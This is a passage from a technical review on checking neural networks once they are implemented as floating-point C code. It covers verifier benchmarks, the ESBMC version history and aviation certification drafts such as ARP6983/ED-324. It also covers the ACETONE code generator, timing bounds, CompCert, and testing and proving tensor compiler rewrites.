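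The library doesn't cause all of the false alarms, because CBMC also raised 24 on the SAT networks, which use only ReLU. When the researchers ran the compiled programs on the inputs from such counterexamples, the outputs satisfied the specification.

One remedy is to give the verifier the library's source code along with the network. Manino and colleagues tried this with two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. MUSL is a widely used C library designed to keep errors small, but it doesn't always round correctly. CORE-MATH rounds correctly, and its developers use algorithms with formal proofs. However, it has no square root, and its sine and cosine need 128-bit arithmetic, which most of the verifiers can't handle, so the experiment left those functions out. The table shows the number of correct and incorrect answers over all 912 tasks.

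| Tool | No library code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 correct, 121 incorrect | 354, 25 | 375, 69 |
| Pinaka | 115, 82 | 123, 5 | 112, 24 |
| ESBMC | 162, 0 | 147, 3 | 131, 0 |
| PeSCo | 49, 10 | 46, 45 | 48, 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37, 0 | 46, 17 | 39, 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36, 12 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2LS | 14, 0 | 0, 0 | 13, 0 |
| DIVINE | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

MUSL helped CBMC and Pinaka most, removing most of their false alarms and leaving the number of correct answers almost unchanged. ESBMC, which already contains models of some library functions based on MUSL, did slightly worse with it, probably because it had more code to analyse. PeSCo did considerably worse, with false proofs rising from 10 to 27 and 18 more false alarms. UAutomizer and DIVINE returned no verdicts with either library, even for programs that never call library functions.

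Library code therefore helps some tools, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale. It also narrows the claim, because a proof that includes MUSL's `tanhf` covers a product that uses that code but may not hold if the manufacturer links a different library. Using ReLU throughout avoids this dependence on the library, so developers who plan to verify the C code have a reason to prefer it.

### Uneven progress

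The benchmark has influenced the development of these tools. Version 1.0 was part of SV-COMP 2024, and developers could inspect the tasks and repair their tools before the competition. The number of incorrect answers fell sharply, and some developers told Manino and colleagues that they had fixed many of the errors in direct response to the benchmark. Version 2.0 joined the competition in 2026 and had a smaller effect.

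An improvement on published tasks doesn't guarantee an equal improvement on new ones. To measure progress over a longer period, the researchers ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on all 912 tasks in version 2.0 of the benchmark.

| ESBMC version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
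| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The peak in 2022 and 2023 came from a bug in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops without unrolling them completely. The 2022 version declared 584 programs safe, but 234 of them weren't. The developers only discovered the bug when NeuroCodeBench 1.0 appeared, so users had relied on the tool for some time without knowing that many of its proofs for such code were wrong.

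The more recent figures are also mixed. The 2025 version solved 69 more tasks than its predecessor, but it gave ten wrong answers, all false proofs, on tasks where its predecessor had given none. One version's clean result is therefore weak evidence that the next will be reliable. The 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114 tasks and ran out of time on the other 798. Anyone who relies on a proof from such a tool should record which version produced it, and checking with a second verifier that uses a different method would add some protection.

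SV-COMP 2026 tests verifiers on floating-point programs more broadly, with no separate category for neural networks. Its floating-point category has 1,400 tasks and a maximum score of 2,371. An ESBMC entry scored highest, with 1,009 (SV-COMP, 2026). Pinaka scored −351 and CBMC −785 because they lost more points for wrong answers than they gained for correct ones. Both ran as inactive tools, with no team maintaining their entries, so these scores may understate what their developers could achieve.

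### How much further network verifiers reach

Network verifiers can handle much larger networks than software verifiers can. According to Manino and colleagues, the best can verify robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, although a few million is still difficult. Lipschitz-based certification goes further, and Murray cites recent work that applies it to models with billions of parameters. These results assume real arithmetic.

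The VNN-COMP tasks allow a direct comparison between network verifiers and software verifiers. Their networks have between 64 and 512 neurons, which is small for a network verifier, and network verifiers supplied the answers for both sets of tasks. Given the same networks as C code, seven of the eight software verifiers solved none of the tasks, and CBMC solved about a quarter of the controller tasks.

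The difference is partly because the tools solve different problems. Over the real numbers, a sum of a thousand products is a single linear expression, which a network verifier can handle in one step. In binary32, it is a sequence of about two thousand rounded operations, and a bit-precise tool has to represent each of them. Manino and colleagues mention indications that the real-valued problem is fundamentally easier, in which case better engineering could reduce the gap but not close it.

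Network verifiers also use the network's structure. The most effective ones combine linear bounds with branch and bound, which Szász and colleagues describe as repeatedly splitting a hard problem into easier ones until a method that takes little compute can solve each part. A typical software verifier does not treat layers specially and processes them only as assignments, loops and comparisons. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt both techniques to floating-point code, but their results do not yet show how well this would work.

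Murray's certifier avoids the bit-level formula because it only needs to bound the total rounding error, and it is fast enough to process all 500,000 test inputs of the HIGGS data set. It also avoids the library problem because its theory only covers activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU and the absolute value. This excludes TanH and the logistic function.

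Such a certifier works from the weights and a model of the arithmetic, and does not analyze the C code. If a code generator left out a bias or used the wrong array index, a software verifier could find the error, but the certificate would stay the same. A developer who chooses the faster method therefore needs separate evidence that the C code computes the function those weights define.

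## How can a trained network be turned into code that meets aviation standards?

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), an established standard for producing evidence that code meets its specification. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and requires more evidence the more severe that effect is.

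Much of that evidence concerns traceability. Developers start from high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that developers must show by testing that the software satisfies each requirement.

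Structural coverage then shows whether those tests are thorough enough. Code that no test executes points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Developers must also consider the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on the program's running time on its hardware, because a correct command that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

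In the |x1 − x2| network, a programmer can justify the weight of −1 because a distance requires a subtraction, but no requirement explains why a weight in a trained network is 0.0731 and not 0.0732. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as a gap in current certification, because engineers can't trace the low-level design that training produces directly to what the aircraft needs. They also can't simply write the missing requirements. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives seeing in poor visibility as an example of a task that conventional engineering can't readily solve.

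The other demands cause less trouble, because a few tests can cover most network code and its running time hardly depends on the input.

### The trained model as the requirement

The proposed solution is to write a precise description of the trained model, which the draft standard calls the Machine Learning Model Description, and treat it as the requirement for the code. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain how this description divides development into two phases in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. In the first, data scientists train a model and check on test data that it performs well enough. In the second, software engineers implement the description and check that the program reproduces the trained model.

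Traceability works again in the second phase. A group of loops in the code traces to one layer in the description, and a constant such as 0.0731 traces to one entry in a list of weights. The reason for that value belongs to the first phase, where the evidence comes from data. If training produced a wrong weight, the description would contain it too, and code that reproduced it would be correct by the standards of the second phase.

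Valot and colleagues describe two laborious ways to manage without such a description. A company could repeat all the first-phase checks on the finished product, or it could work out exactly how the training framework performs its arithmetic and copy that. The second approach would work for only one version of the framework, which changes regularly.

The description must be written before the code, or it will only record what the programmer did. It must also be unambiguous. Suppose the only instruction is to average each 3 × 3 window of the image. At a corner, only four of the window's nine positions lie inside the image. If all four pixels are 9, one programmer may divide their sum by nine and get 4, while another divides by four and gets 9. Both have followed the description, so no test based on it can show which of them is wrong.

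### Where the rules stand

The standard will have two names, ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, its European counterpart. The joint committee began work in 2019. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the supporting examples are due in mid-2027.

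The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. It also stops at level C, so developers can't use it for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on its own rules. Its paper for a September 2026 conference lists the main documents so far (EASA, 2026). The second issue of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, gives guidance on systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A proposed third issue, published in June 2026, extends the guidance to advanced automation, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

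The formal rulemaking began with proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A company seeking approval for a network today therefore has drafts and guidance but no finished standard.

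### How much a description can fix

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each including the ones before it. The table shows these levels for the |x1 − x2| network.

| Level | What the description fixes | In the small network |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function | y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result doesn't fit | All values are binary32, and a result that is too large becomes infinity |
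| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | Multiply each input by its weight, add the two products, then add the bias |
| SL3 | How the operations use the hardware, including the rounding rule | Round each product before adding it, or use an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding |

A program that matches the training framework at SL3 gives bit-for-bit identical results. At lower levels, its results may differ slightly from the trained model's, so developers need to know how large a difference they can accept.

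ONNX, the usual file format, doesn't even reach SL1. Valot and colleagues find that it defines its operators mathematically but sometimes omits critical details. It records the number format of each array but doesn't define what happens when a result falls outside that format's range. It also doesn't fix the order of additions, which SL2 requires.

The definitions of ONNX operators also change. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 successive operator sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates to existing operators. An ONNX file specifies which set it uses, so anyone who treats the file as a requirement has to keep the matching definitions with it.

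### The safety-related ONNX profile

One response, which came partly from aviation, is to define a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical use. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extended another exchange format, NNEF, so that it could also describe how a model's computation runs in parallel. The paper also announced a working group for an aeronautical profile of ONNX. In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues still called the ONNX community's work on a safety-related profile embryonic.

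That effort, now known as SONNX, has since produced its first technical results. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and Critical Software among SONNX's members. The company describes two papers accepted for workshops and conferences in 2026. The first gives each operator a mathematical specification and an implementation specification, both formal, and proves that the implementation specification is faithful to the mathematical one. A tool can then extract C code from the implementation specification.

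The second paper takes a similar approach to whole graphs. An ONNX graph often allows several execution orders, for example when two branches don't depend on each other. The upper specification allows all of these orders, while the lower one specifies a single order and comes with a proof that it conforms to the upper one.

The verified implementation's most immediate use is probably as a reference. A developer could run it and a fast implementation on the same inputs, and a disagreement beyond rounding would mean that the fast one was wrong. Developers now usually compare with ONNX Runtime or a training framework, neither of which is verified. The profile is still unfinished. *SONNX*, Jenn's talk at a 2026 design conference, presented the group's aims, methods and "initial results".

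### How close the program has to be

A program can preserve everything the data scientists checked without matching the training framework bit for bit. Valot and colleagues make this precise with an error budget. If the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.55 and the limit is 1.0, the program's output can differ from the model's by up to 0.45 without its error on that data exceeding the limit.

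Other measures need other formulas. One is R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and falls as the squared errors grow relative to the variance of the true values. If the program differs from the model by at most ε on every test input, then

```
fall in R²  ≤  (ε² + 2 × ε × MAE) / variance of the true values
```

where MAE is the model's mean absolute error. Valot and colleagues use the size of the bias, the average error, in place of the MAE. Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, so it can be much smaller. That makes their budget too generous in the worst case, because the program's deviations could push every error in the direction it already has.

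Valot and colleagues applied the method to two helicopter networks. The first estimates the aircraft's weight using LSTM layers, which process a sequence of readings. The second estimates the loads on the aircraft using three fully connected layers. R² sets the tightest limit on ε for both networks, tied with a closely related measure for the second. They calculate limits of 0.008 and 0.015. Calculating the limits with the MAE in the formula, using the rounded figures in their paper, gives about 0.003 for both.

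They then ran each network in several forms and recorded the largest difference from the trained model, over 4,288 inputs for the first network and 2,000 for the second.

| Program | Weight estimator | Load estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Binary32, modified ONNX Runtime, Intel server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| Binary32, generated C, embedded PowerPC processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| Binary16, server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
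| Bfloat16, server | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The generated C code passes easily, with differences about 4,000 times smaller than even the stricter limit. Valot and colleagues reject bfloat16 and the two smallest integer formats for both networks, and 14-bit integers for the load estimator. The verdicts are the same under the stricter limit, except that binary16 becomes borderline for the weight estimator.

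This method also separates the work of the two teams. The engineers who test the program need only the description, the limit and a set of reference outputs, not the true weight of any helicopter.

However, the largest difference in a sample isn't an upper bound for all inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the limit to future research. Murray's bound on rounding errors might provide that proof for the load estimator, which is a fully connected ReLU network. The bound wouldn't work for the weight estimator, because LSTM layers normally use TanH and the logistic function.

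None of the C generators the team considered supported LSTM layers, so the engineers rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE, a modelling tool with its own C generator. They also had to modify every exported ONNX file to suit the generators. Each of these changes could alter the function the network computes. Valot and colleagues note that without a qualified tool, a good service record or a review, it is unclear whether the modified model is still equivalent to the original.

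### ACETONE

ACETONE, one of the generators in that experiment, was designed for certification. Developed by ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse, it turns a trained feed-forward network, in which data pass through the layers in one direction without loops, into C (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, *ACETONE*, 2022). It starts from a detailed description of the network, with a mathematical definition for each kind of layer, and produces code that a reviewer can trace back to that description.

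A template supplies the C code for each layer. The generator fills in the sizes, places the layers one after another in a single function and adds short loops that pass the output of one layer to the next. For a convolution, the user can choose between several routines, including a plain version with six nested loops. For six 5 × 5 filters on a 32 × 32 monochrome image, such code looks roughly like this:

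```c
for (int f = 0; f < 6; f++)                  /* filters      */
  for (int i = 0; i < 28; i++)               /* output rows  */
    for (int j = 0; j < 28; j++) {           /* output cols  */
      float s = b[f];
      for (int c = 0; c < 1; c++)            /* channels     */
        for (int m = 0; m < 5; m++)          /* filter rows  */
          for (int n = 0; n < 5; n++)        /* filter cols  */
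            s += w[f][c][m][n] * in[c][i + m][j + n];
      out[f][i][j] = relu(s);
    }
```

Choosing one of the matrix-multiplication routines instead may change the order of additions.

ACETONE's developers tested semantics preservation by comparing outputs rather than proving it. The procedure in the repository for ONERA's *ACETONE* is to run the network in Keras, generate and compile the C code, run it on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The two published examples, a collision-avoidance network and the digit-recognition network LeNet-5, use 1,000 inputs each.

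Such a test should find most mistakes in a template, because a wrong index or a missing bias normally affects almost every output. It may miss an isolated error, such as a wrong weight in a ReLU unit that returns zero for all 1,000 inputs.

De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues compared ACETONE with Keras2c, which also generates C from Keras models, and with uTVM, a version of the TVM deep learning compiler for small devices. They used uTVM with a static runtime, so generated code replaced the step of reading the graph during execution. Accuracy alone is unlikely to be enough to choose between C generators. In the later helicopter experiment, ACETONE and onnx2c, which wasn't designed around certification, both differed from the trained load estimator by at most 0.0000007. The stronger argument for ACETONE is that its code is easier to trace and to analyse for timing.

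### Bounding the running time

A developer can measure a program's running time, but the slowest run in a set of measurements may not be the slowest run possible. Static timing analysis computes an upper bound without running the program. OTAWA, the tool that ACETONE's developers use, is one of several that do this. The usual method has four steps:

1. Reconstruct from the machine code which stretches of instructions can follow which.
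2. Find the greatest number of times that each loop can repeat.
3. Use a model of the processor to bound the number of cycles that each stretch can take.
4. Find the path through the program with the largest total.

If stretch b takes at most t_b cycles and runs n_b times, the total is at most the sum of t_b × n_b, and the analysis maximizes this sum over the permitted counts.

The execution time of the convolution above is easy to bound because all its loop limits are constants. The innermost line runs exactly 6 × 28 × 28 × 5 × 5 = 117,600 times for any image. If each pass takes at most 20 cycles, all the passes together take at most 2,352,000 cycles. Only the ReLU's execution time depends on the data, and the analysis can assume the slower outcome each time without raising the bound much.

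Static memory helps with the third step. When the compiler gives every array a fixed address, the analyser can determine which addresses the program reads and often whether the data will be in the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor. Requesting memory while the program runs would make those addresses harder to predict, and the request itself can take a variable amount of time or fail.

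An inference engine lacks these constant limits. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) argues that the source code of common frameworks is often unsuitable for static timing analysis, which leaves developers with measurements and weak guarantees. Its solution, which resembles ACETONE, is to compile a Keras model into C that uses only simple constructs and run it on hardware with predictable timing.

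Code built from plain loops runs more slowly because it uses little of a modern processor's parallelism and spends extra time copying arrays between layers. Code like ACETONE's also doesn't use graphics processors or other accelerators, though in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) consider the aeronautical sector not yet ready for them. They measured 2.42 billion cycles for one run of an image network based on GoogLeNet on a single core, which is more than two seconds per image at a billion cycles per second.

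### Spreading the work over several cores

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues recover some of the lost speed by dividing the layers between processor cores. They treat the network as a graph in which every layer has a WCET and every connection has a delay, which applies only when the two layers run on different cores. A schedule gives each core a fixed list of layers with starting times. The generator fixes this schedule in advance, so the order of the layers does not depend on events during the flight.

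Finding the shortest schedule for running a network's layers on several cores is NP-complete. An earlier formulation has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of two layers and two cores. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues removed these variables and expressed the delays through the finishing times of the layers. Unlike the earlier formulation, theirs let a solver find at least one schedule within an hour for every random graph setting they tried with 20 or 50 layers. The solver still averaged at least 54 minutes for 50 layers. A simpler method took at most about two minutes per graph and came close to the best schedules. It sometimes repeats a layer on a second core, because recomputing a result can take less time than waiting for it.

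The generator writes one C function per core. To send a result to another core, a core waits until a shared flag shows that the buffer is free, copies the result into the buffer and changes the flag. The receiving core waits for that change, copies the result out and changes the flag again. Four cores need 24 shared variables for this, counting each buffer as one variable.

The team tested the method on the network based on GoogLeNet, which has two modules with four independent branches each. The table gives the results in billions of cycles. The branched part also includes the pooling layer just before the first module.

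| | One core | Four cores | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTAWA bound, whole network | 29.0 | 26.8 | 8% |
| OTAWA bound, branched part | 4.81 | 2.60 | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 | 2.22 | 8% |
| Measured, branched part | 0.272 | 0.186 | 31% |

The overall gain is small because two convolutions at the start account for 83% of the single-core bound, and all four cores compute both of them in full. A user could split those layers by hand before generating the code. The measured gain of 8% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, because the branched part saved 0.086 billion cycles, less than 4% of the total, and the other layers took almost the same time as before.

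OTAWA has no model of the chip in the experiment, so the team analysed code compiled for a different Arm processor. The OTAWA figures therefore aren't bounds for the experiment's chip, and the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. The analysis also leaves out the delays that arise when several cores use the memory at once, which the team proposes to cover with an added margin. Those delays can be large. The input layer took more than three times as long when four cores ran it as when one did.

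The measurements also show why developers want static bounds. A layer that joins the branches took about a million cycles in one of ten runs and about half as many in the other nine. A developer who had seen only those nine runs would have underestimated the layer's worst time by about a factor of two.

### From C to machine code

A compiler bug could still invalidate anything established about the C source. Turning off optimisation, as Valot and colleagues did, makes the machine code easier to compare with the source but also slower. CompCert, a C compiler sold by AbsInt, does optimise the code, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the C program prescribes.

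The proof covers every program that CompCert compiles successfully, so nobody has to repeat it for each network. It also covers floating-point arithmetic, so CompCert may not reorder a sum or merge a multiplication with an addition if that would change the result. This removes much of the uncertainty that Valot and colleagues place at SL3. It also means that if a software verifier proves that the C program's output stays below 200, the compiled program's output does too, provided that the verifier and CompCert interpret C in the same way.

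AbsInt reports in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* that the CompCert compiler was qualified at the beginning of 2026 for a computer in the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional turboprops. According to AbsInt, this is the first time that developers of critical avionics software can claim credit under DO-178C for using a particular compiler. In practice, formal verification of the source code can replace some tests of the machine code. The announcement doesn't mention neural networks, and no known source connects the qualification with one.

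CompCert's proof would cover only the compilation of a network's generated C to assembly code, which another tool then turns into the final binary. The proof doesn't bound the running time, so the machine code would still need a WCET analysis. If an exporter changed a layer or a generator copied a weight wrongly, CompCert would preserve the mistake in the compiled code. For ACETONE and similar generators, the evidence against such mistakes still comes from comparing outputs on a limited set of inputs.

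## Can optimising compilers and GPU kernels be checked?

Researchers can now prove that many individual compiler steps and GPU kernels compute the right mathematical function. Most of these proofs ignore rounding, and none covers everything a mainstream neural network compiler does to a model. Unlike CompCert, neural network compilers get much of their speed from reordering floating-point sums.

### What a tensor compiler changes

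Deep learning compilers, also called tensor compilers, repeatedly replace parts of a program with faster code. Well-known examples are TVM, XLA (which accepts models from TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX) and compilers built with the MLIR toolkit. The table lists some common replacements and their effect on the output when the compiler makes them correctly.

| Change | What the compiler does | Effect on the output |
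|---|---|---|
| Operator fusion | Applies ReLU to each sum immediately instead of storing all the sums first | None, unless the fused kernel rounds at different points |
| Memory layout | Stores a matrix column by column instead of row by row | None |
| Reordered sums | Adds up blocks of products in parallel, then adds the block totals | Often changes the last few digits |
| Lower precision | Replaces binary32 numbers with 16-bit or 8-bit ones | Changes the function |

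The compiler can also introduce an error with each change. For example, in a matrix with two rows and three columns, the first number of the second row is in the fourth position if the matrix is stored by rows, but in the second if it is stored by columns. A kernel that assumes the wrong layout will read a different weight without crashing.

### Folding batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which keeps a layer's outputs in a similar range during training. After training, its constants are fixed. It subtracts a mean μ from each output, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a factor γ and adds a constant β. For a layer with one input, the program computes:

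```
z = w × x + b
y = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β
```

Both lines are linear, so a compiler can merge them into one by changing the weight and the bias:

```
w' = γ × w / σ
b' = γ × (b − μ) / σ + β
y  = w' × x + b'
```

Over the real numbers, the transformed program computes exactly the same y as the original for every x, and it no longer needs a normalisation step. If the unit has more inputs, the compiler multiplies each of its weights by γ/σ.

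Now suppose that w = 2, b = 0, μ = 200, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.1. Then w' is 1 and b' is −99.9, so the folded layer computes y = x − 99.9. For x = 100, the two versions should both return 0.1, but in binary32 they differ:

| | Original | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Constant to add at the end | 0.1 | −99.90000153 |
| Result before adding it | (200 − 200) / 2 = 0 | 100 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.09999847 |

Binary32 numbers near −99.9 are about 0.0000076 apart, and the closest one is −99.90000153. The stored value of 0.1 is off by only about 1.5 × 10^−9, so folding made the error about a thousand times larger.

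The difference is still tiny, and both versions are acceptable implementations of the layer. But a specification might require y ≥ β whenever x ≥ 100. The real-valued model satisfies it, and so does the original program for every such binary32 input, because none of its steps can take the result below β. The folded program violates it at x = 100. A proof about the original model is therefore not practically sound for the compiled program. Running the network verifier on the folded weights would reveal this particular violation, because the error is now in the stored bias, but that requires access to the weights after compilation.

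### Three kinds of equality

Whether a proof about a network survives compilation depends on what "equal" means in the evidence about the compiler.

If two programs agree bit for bit on every input, anything proved about one also holds for the other. If their outputs provably differ by at most some tolerance, a property carries over when it holds by more than that tolerance. If they would agree only under exact real arithmetic, a proof about the real-valued model still applies to the function that the compiled program approximates, but the program's rounding error needs a separate bound.

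Quantised networks are easier to check because two integer programs that are equal over the whole numbers also agree bit for bit, provided nothing overflows.

### Testing on random inputs

In practice, developers mostly compare the compiled program's outputs with those of a reference program on random inputs. This finds many bugs. By 2021, researchers had catalogued 603 bugs from 15 months of fixes in three tensor compilers: 318 in TVM, 145 in Facebook's Glow and 140 in Intel's nGraph.

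A tester that uses only ordinary models exercises a small part of a compiler. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *NNSmith*, therefore generate the models as well:

1. The tool builds a random graph of operators, using a solver to ensure that the tensor shapes fit together.
2. The compiler under test and a reference backend each turn the graph into a running program.
3. A search finds weights and inputs for which no operator produces an infinity or a NaN.
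4. The tool runs both programs on them and compares the outputs.

The search in step 3 matters because infinities can hide a bug. If a compiler miscompiles a convolution and the next operator raises the result to a huge power, both programs may return infinity. With PyTorch's default weights, 56.8% of the generated graphs with 20 operators produced an infinity or a NaN somewhere. The search avoided them for 98% of models.

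In seven months, NNSmith found 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Developers confirmed 58 of them and fixed 51.

Compilers still produce wrong results. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports, among other bugs, six cases in which Inductor, PyTorch's compiler, generated wrong code. The maintainers had fixed one, confirmed four and marked the last as "not planned". *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) cites reports of compiled PyTorch programs that ignored an assignment or added tensors of complex numbers incorrectly.

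Some errors appear only after the first run. PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore keep compiled code for reuse, and a later call can return a wrong result because of what an earlier call left behind. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) describes a search of these frameworks' public bug reports that found 135 candidates before the researchers removed irrelevant ones. A test that compiles every model afresh and runs it once can't find such errors.

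These figures show that miscompilation happens, but they are not error rates. Many come from people who searched for it using unusual graphs, so they reveal little about the risk for an ordinary network.

Comparing outputs can also miss real mistakes. Correct optimisations change the last digits, so the tester has to tolerate small differences, and a mistake can produce differences just as small. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an optimisation that wrongly removes a clipping operation, which limits values to a fixed range. If few test values fall outside the range, the results look fine, but the model may be less accurate in use. A network-level proof carries over to the implementation only if the tolerance holds on all inputs, and passing such a test shows only that it held on the tested ones.

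### Proving a rewrite rule once

Compilers make many of their changes by applying fixed rules. Each rule has a pattern, a replacement and sometimes a precondition, and the compiler applies it wherever the pattern occurs and any precondition holds. If someone proves a rule correct, its individual uses don't need checking.

XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 such rules. The developers test them on examples, and sometimes restrict a rule to cases they find easy to reason about. For example, one rule merges padding, which adds zeros to an image, into the convolution that follows. A comment in the code says the rule skips padding that also puts zeros between the pixels because the developers chose not to think through that case.

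*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves such rules automatically for tensors of any size and any rank (number of axes). Testing a rule on vectors isn't enough, because one of the paper's examples holds for vectors but fails at higher ranks. The left side of this rule keeps roughly the first half of the elements along each axis, and the right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose index, counting from 0, is at least 1 on all axes.

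For the vector (1, 2, 3, 4), the left side keeps (1, 2), the right side keeps (1, 3), and both end up as (1, 0). For a 4 × 4 matrix that contains the numbers 1 to 16 row by row, the results differ:

```
left side      right side
 1  2           1  3
 5  0           9  0
```

No tool can check every possible rank separately, so Arora and colleagues calculate a rank that is high enough. Suppose that a rule fails for a tensor with many axes. The counterexample includes one position at which the two sides differ. They show that it is possible to delete an axis and still have a counterexample, as long as there are more axes than the rule needs to tell its cases apart. Each condition in the rule requires keeping at most one axis. So does each pair of positions that the rule reads from the same tensor, because the two positions must stay different. This gives the bound

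```
number of conditions  +  n × (n − 1) / 2  for each tensor
```

where n is the number of different positions that the rule reads from that tensor. The bound is never less than 1. In the example, the two sides read from different positions, which makes one pair, and share one condition, so the bound is 2. A rule of this form that holds for vectors and matrices holds for every rank. When axes have different roles, the tool calculates a bound for each group and checks all the combinations.

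Z3 then looks for a counterexample at each rank up to the bound. It treats the tensor's sizes as arbitrary whole numbers and its contents as arbitrary values, so one proof covers all sizes. It checks that the two sides have the same shape, that no read is out of bounds, and that the values at an arbitrary position are equal.

TensorRight proved 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in under a second each:

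| Kind of rule | Rules in XLA | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar functions | 10 | 1 |
| Sums and other reductions | 22 | 17 |
| Rules that depend on the memory layout | 29 | 0 |
| Other changes to shape or position | 58 | 52 |

It also proved a more general version of the padding rule, without the restriction. The new formula accounts for convolutions that spread out their input by inserting zeros. If a convolution spreads its input by a factor of 3, each zero of earlier padding takes up three positions, so the merged padding must be three times as wide.

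TensorRight treats two sums as equal if they add up the same values, but the user has to suggest how the values in one sum correspond to those in the other. This was enough for 13 of the 17 reduction rules. For the other four, the user has to complete the last part of the proof by hand.

TensorRight proves equality for Boolean values, integers and real numbers. Rules that only move numbers around involve no rounding, so they are exact in binary32 too. But a rule that reorders a sum also passes, even though it can change the binary32 result, and the batch-normalisation fold would pass under the same notion of equality. The proofs also cover only the rules as Arora and colleagues wrote them in TensorRight's own language. XLA applies its rules through separate C++ code, which could contain mistakes the proofs don't cover.

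### Validating each compilation

Translation validation checks a compiler's output every time it runs, rather than proving the compiler itself correct. This suits compilers that change every day, because there is no compiler proof to redo after each change. *A Systematic Translation Validation Framework for Mlir-Based Compilers* (2024) describes a tool that takes a pair of MLIR programs, checks that their functions have compatible inputs and outputs, and translates both into formulas for Z3. In such a tool, the solver searches for an input on which the new program behaves in a way the old one doesn't allow. If none exists, that compilation was correct, even if the compiler has bugs elsewhere.

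Representing every floating-point operation bit by bit makes the formulas very large, as it does for software verifiers. A check this exact would also reject reordered sums, which developers often allow on purpose.

An early validator for MLIR avoids both by giving the solver only a few facts about arithmetic. It represents addition as an unknown function with a few known properties, such as that a + b equals b + a and that adding anything to NaN gives NaN. If the solver can't find a counterexample for any function with these properties, the change is also correct for binary32 addition, bit for bit. This works when a compiler mainly moves data or merges loops. To accept a reordered sum, the validator has to assume that order doesn't matter, so its result ignores rounding differences.

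This kind of check can expose very small errors. MLIR used to simplify x + 0 to x, which is wrong when x is the floating-point value −0. Because −0 + 0 gives +0, the simplified program could return a zero with the wrong sign. That matters if the program later divides by it, because 1/(−0) is minus infinity. The developers have since fixed this simplification.

The validator confirmed all the tested compilation steps for a small text-classification network, after its developers split the program into functions of about ten instructions. On two image networks, it failed at two of the steps because they used operations it did not support.

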